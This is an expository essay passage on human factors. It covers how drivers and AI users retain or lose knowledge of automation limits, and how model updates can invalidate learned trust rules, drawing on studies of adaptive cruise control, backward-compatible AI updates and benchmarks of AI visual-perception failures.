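Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, studied what people learn from owning a car, without taking a course. They recruited people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and gave them the same test six times over 24 weeks, and 37 people finished.

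| | Week 1 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers about what the system does | 90% | 88% |
| Right answers about its limitations | 58% | 66% |
| Confidence in their answers (25 to 100) | 71 | 84 |

The gain on limitations was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07) and may have come partly from seeing the same questions six times. The rise in confidence was much clearer. By the end, 12 of the 37 owners were in a group that averaged only 67% on the test but was almost as confident as the best-informed group. These 12 worry me more than owners who know little and are aware of it, because they have no reason to look anything up. Their scores had also dropped slightly since the first week, but Carney and colleagues grouped the owners by their final results, so a group with low final scores was likely to appear to have learned nothing.

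Twenty-seven of the owners then drove in a simulator where the cruise control did not respond to a slow motorcycle or to a vehicle that had drifted towards the shoulder, and where the car later headed for roadworks. Their test scores did not predict how soon they reacted in any of the three events. Carney and colleagues also compared them with drivers from an earlier study, some of whom the researchers had screened and trained to have strong mental models. Those drivers reacted sooner than the owners to the motorcycle, but not reliably sooner in the other two events. Six months of ownership had taught people some of what training teaches, but apparently less about motorcycles. The comparison is loose because the screening may account for part of the trained drivers' advantage, and nobody retested the trained drivers six months later.

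### Direct tests of retention

To answer this question, researchers would need to train people on a system's limits, let them use it for months, and then test whether they catch its failures. No such study seems to exist, and the closest ones cover days or weeks.

In the Michigan comparison of manuals, tablets and simulators, drivers still scored far better than before training when they came back within a week. In DeGuzman's online experiment, the follow-up came at least four weeks later, and the extra wariness that followed the video about limits was no longer detectable. Losing it probably did little harm, since it had not come with better judgement. In the 2016 process-control experiment, the kind of failure people had met in training still affected their errors a week later. That delay rules out a passing mood, but a longer follow-up would be needed to work out how often a plant should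 repeat the training.

Knowledge of driving theory has been studied over years, though it is only an analogy for knowledge of automation. *Predictors of long-term knowledge retention in the driver theory test* reports how 50,857 people did on 20 new theory questions. Knowledge had grown over the years on some questions and shrunk on others. This may be because people use some of this knowledge when they drive, while other questions test isolated rules. The Ford's 65 mph rule is an isolated rule for almost everyone, because most owners will never see it operate.

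### What a refresher would have to do

Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of limitations from time to time, for instance through a tutoring system built into the car, but they did not test this. Skitka's students saw the reminder "Verify" with every prompt, and it made no difference, so frequency alone won't help. A car could instead show one limitation when it becomes relevant. The Ford measures its speed, so it could show a line about stopped vehicles when the driver sets the cruise control above 65 mph. A driver who commutes daily would soon stop reading it, so it should probably appear only every few weeks, perhaps with a different limitation each time.

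Repeating a warning gives no new evidence to a driver who has stopped believing it, but a simulated failure does. The simulation would have to show a failure she is unlikely to meet otherwise, realistically enough that she recognises the same situation on the road, and it would have to be repeated before the effect wears off. We don't know how long the effect lasts. In the spacecraft experiment, people who had met one false diagnosis were still checking more carefully two hours later, after their trust had recovered. That is encouraging, but two hours is much shorter than six months.

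A carmaker can't make its cruise control ignore a stopped car on a public road to train drivers, so they would need a simulator or a test track. Staged failures are easier to arrange for users of AI models. An employer could occasionally insert a wrong recommendation among the real ones, see whether the user catches it, and tell her immediately afterwards, before anyone acts on it. She should also learn how many of the errors were planted, or she may conclude that the model has become worse.

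### When an update makes the lesson false

A refresher can't rescue a lesson that was true of last year's version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem and called an update compatible to the extent that it keeps working where the old version worked. Their measure is:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

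*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper on the same work, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, where she still trusts it.

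A test of this effect used the production-line game with Marvin, the simulated AI. After 75 of 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which only removed errors. For example, if Marvin used to fail on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors in new places. Players did better after the compatible update, but those who got the incompatible one did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn a new rule.

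The loss can be large under the game's payments, which are a gain of 4 cents for accepting a right judgement and a loss of 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Suppose a player knows that Marvin fails on blue squares, which make up 20 of every 100 objects. She accepts the other 80 and earns 320 cents. Marvin then improves and fails on only 15 of every 100 objects, none of them blue squares.

| What she does | Right judgements accepted | Wrong judgements accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
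|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule, before the update | 80 | 0 | 320 cents |
| Old rule, after the update | 65 | 15 | 20 cents |
| New rule, after the update | 85 | 0 | 340 cents |

Accepting everything would now earn her 100 cents, so her outdated rule is worse than no rule, even though the update's compatibility of 81% (65 ÷ 80) sounds harmless. A player who learns the new rule, however, earns slightly more on every later object. She would need about 15 objects under the new rule to make up for each one she judged by the old rule, and the experiment ended 75 rounds after the update. Over thousands of cases, players could still earn more with the better Marvin.

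Players could also see their losses immediately, whereas the doctor has to wait up to 30 days to learn whether a patient came back, and may take much longer to notice that her rule has failed.

Real updates can be far less compatible than this one. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 cases and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The larger training sets made every model more accurate, but compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%. (Few products change as much between versions as a model that suddenly gets 25 times as much data.) Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train the new model to minimise:

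total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger weight λ makes the training penalise new errors more. In these experiments, moderately increasing compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility could reduce it considerably.

The same reasoning applies to the Ford. If an update raised the speed above which the car ignores stopped vehicles from 65 to 75 mph, a driver who had learned the old rule would sometimes brake unnecessarily. If the update lowered that speed to 45 mph, she would wrongly expect the car to respond to a stopped vehicle at 55. Changing cars can have the same effect, since some Volvos stop responding to stationary vehicles at 44 mph.

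People do not reliably notice such changes on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which simply telling people about an update helped repair their trust after failures. Repaired trust doesn't help users if the new version fails in places they don't know about. A notice would help more if it listed the kinds of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Developers can find these by running both versions on the same test cases.

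### Lists of weaknesses in current models

Training based on a list of AI models' known failures may become outdated as the models change. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam rising from them in a picture. They started with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026, then wrote close variants. In results they published that November, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

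A lesson saying that AI models can't count mugs would therefore be mostly wrong about the best models. But the same five averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every try and every variant of a question, compared with 100% when one success in several tries was enough. This inconsistency makes teaching harder, because a user who tries an example from the list will probably see the model get it right and conclude that the whole list is out of date.

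The errors have a broad pattern, since 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception. By the measures that Stringham and colleagues proposed, this pattern has high coverage but a very low error ratio. If a model got 3% of all questions wrong and half of the questions involved images, it would be wrong on about 4.4% of the image questions. That is an error ratio of 0.05, well below the 0.5 cut-off for a pattern worth teaching. Avoiding the model on image questions would help only people who answer more than 95.6% of them correctly. Many people are that accurate with a picture of mugs, though, and the lesson "look at the picture yourself" takes only a second or two to apply and doesn't require a list of error patterns.

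As of mid-2026, models still failed almost completely at other visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tests tasks that require active looking, the best of six models solved nine of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96%. The models mostly solved different problems, so a list of the problems one model can solve would be of little use with another. *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November with 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

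Visual perception has thus remained a weak area, while many of the individual examples are out of date. GPT-4o likewise had only one group of school maths skills worth teaching users about, where GPT-3.5 had five. A broad category will probably stay accurate longer than a list of examples, but it gives less information about which answers are wrong. Anyone who teaches from a list should label it with the date and model version, and rerun each example several times before the next class.

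### Will people take the lessons?

Repeated lessons can help only if people take them. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), by Richard Greatbatch and colleagues, describes an on-road test of whether drivers would. Participants drove a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E for 107 miles with its partial automation, believing it was a prototype electric car. Nobody told them to use the training materials. Half could watch a video while parked, and the other half got invitations at set points along the route to play short interactive lessons. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

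More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and most seemed to pay attention. Participants were also more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book. This is striking for voluntary training. The driver in the Culver City crash had a manual and never opened it, whereas these drivers were offered the lessons and only had to accept.

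The study's conditions favoured learning. Volunteers who know that researchers are interested in the car may be more willing to learn about it than an owner driving to work. The researchers also chose a route with light traffic and timed each lesson for a straight stretch where nobody was merging. A commercial version would have to identify such moments by itself, or its lessons could distract drivers from the road.

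The study also covered only one drive, so it does not show whether people would keep accepting lessons. An owner might accept every lesson in her first week but dismiss the same invitation in her sixth month, when she is more confident but, by Carney and colleagues' figures, may still get a third of the questions about limitations wrong. The study measured only whether people took the lessons, not whether they learned from them or drove differently afterwards.
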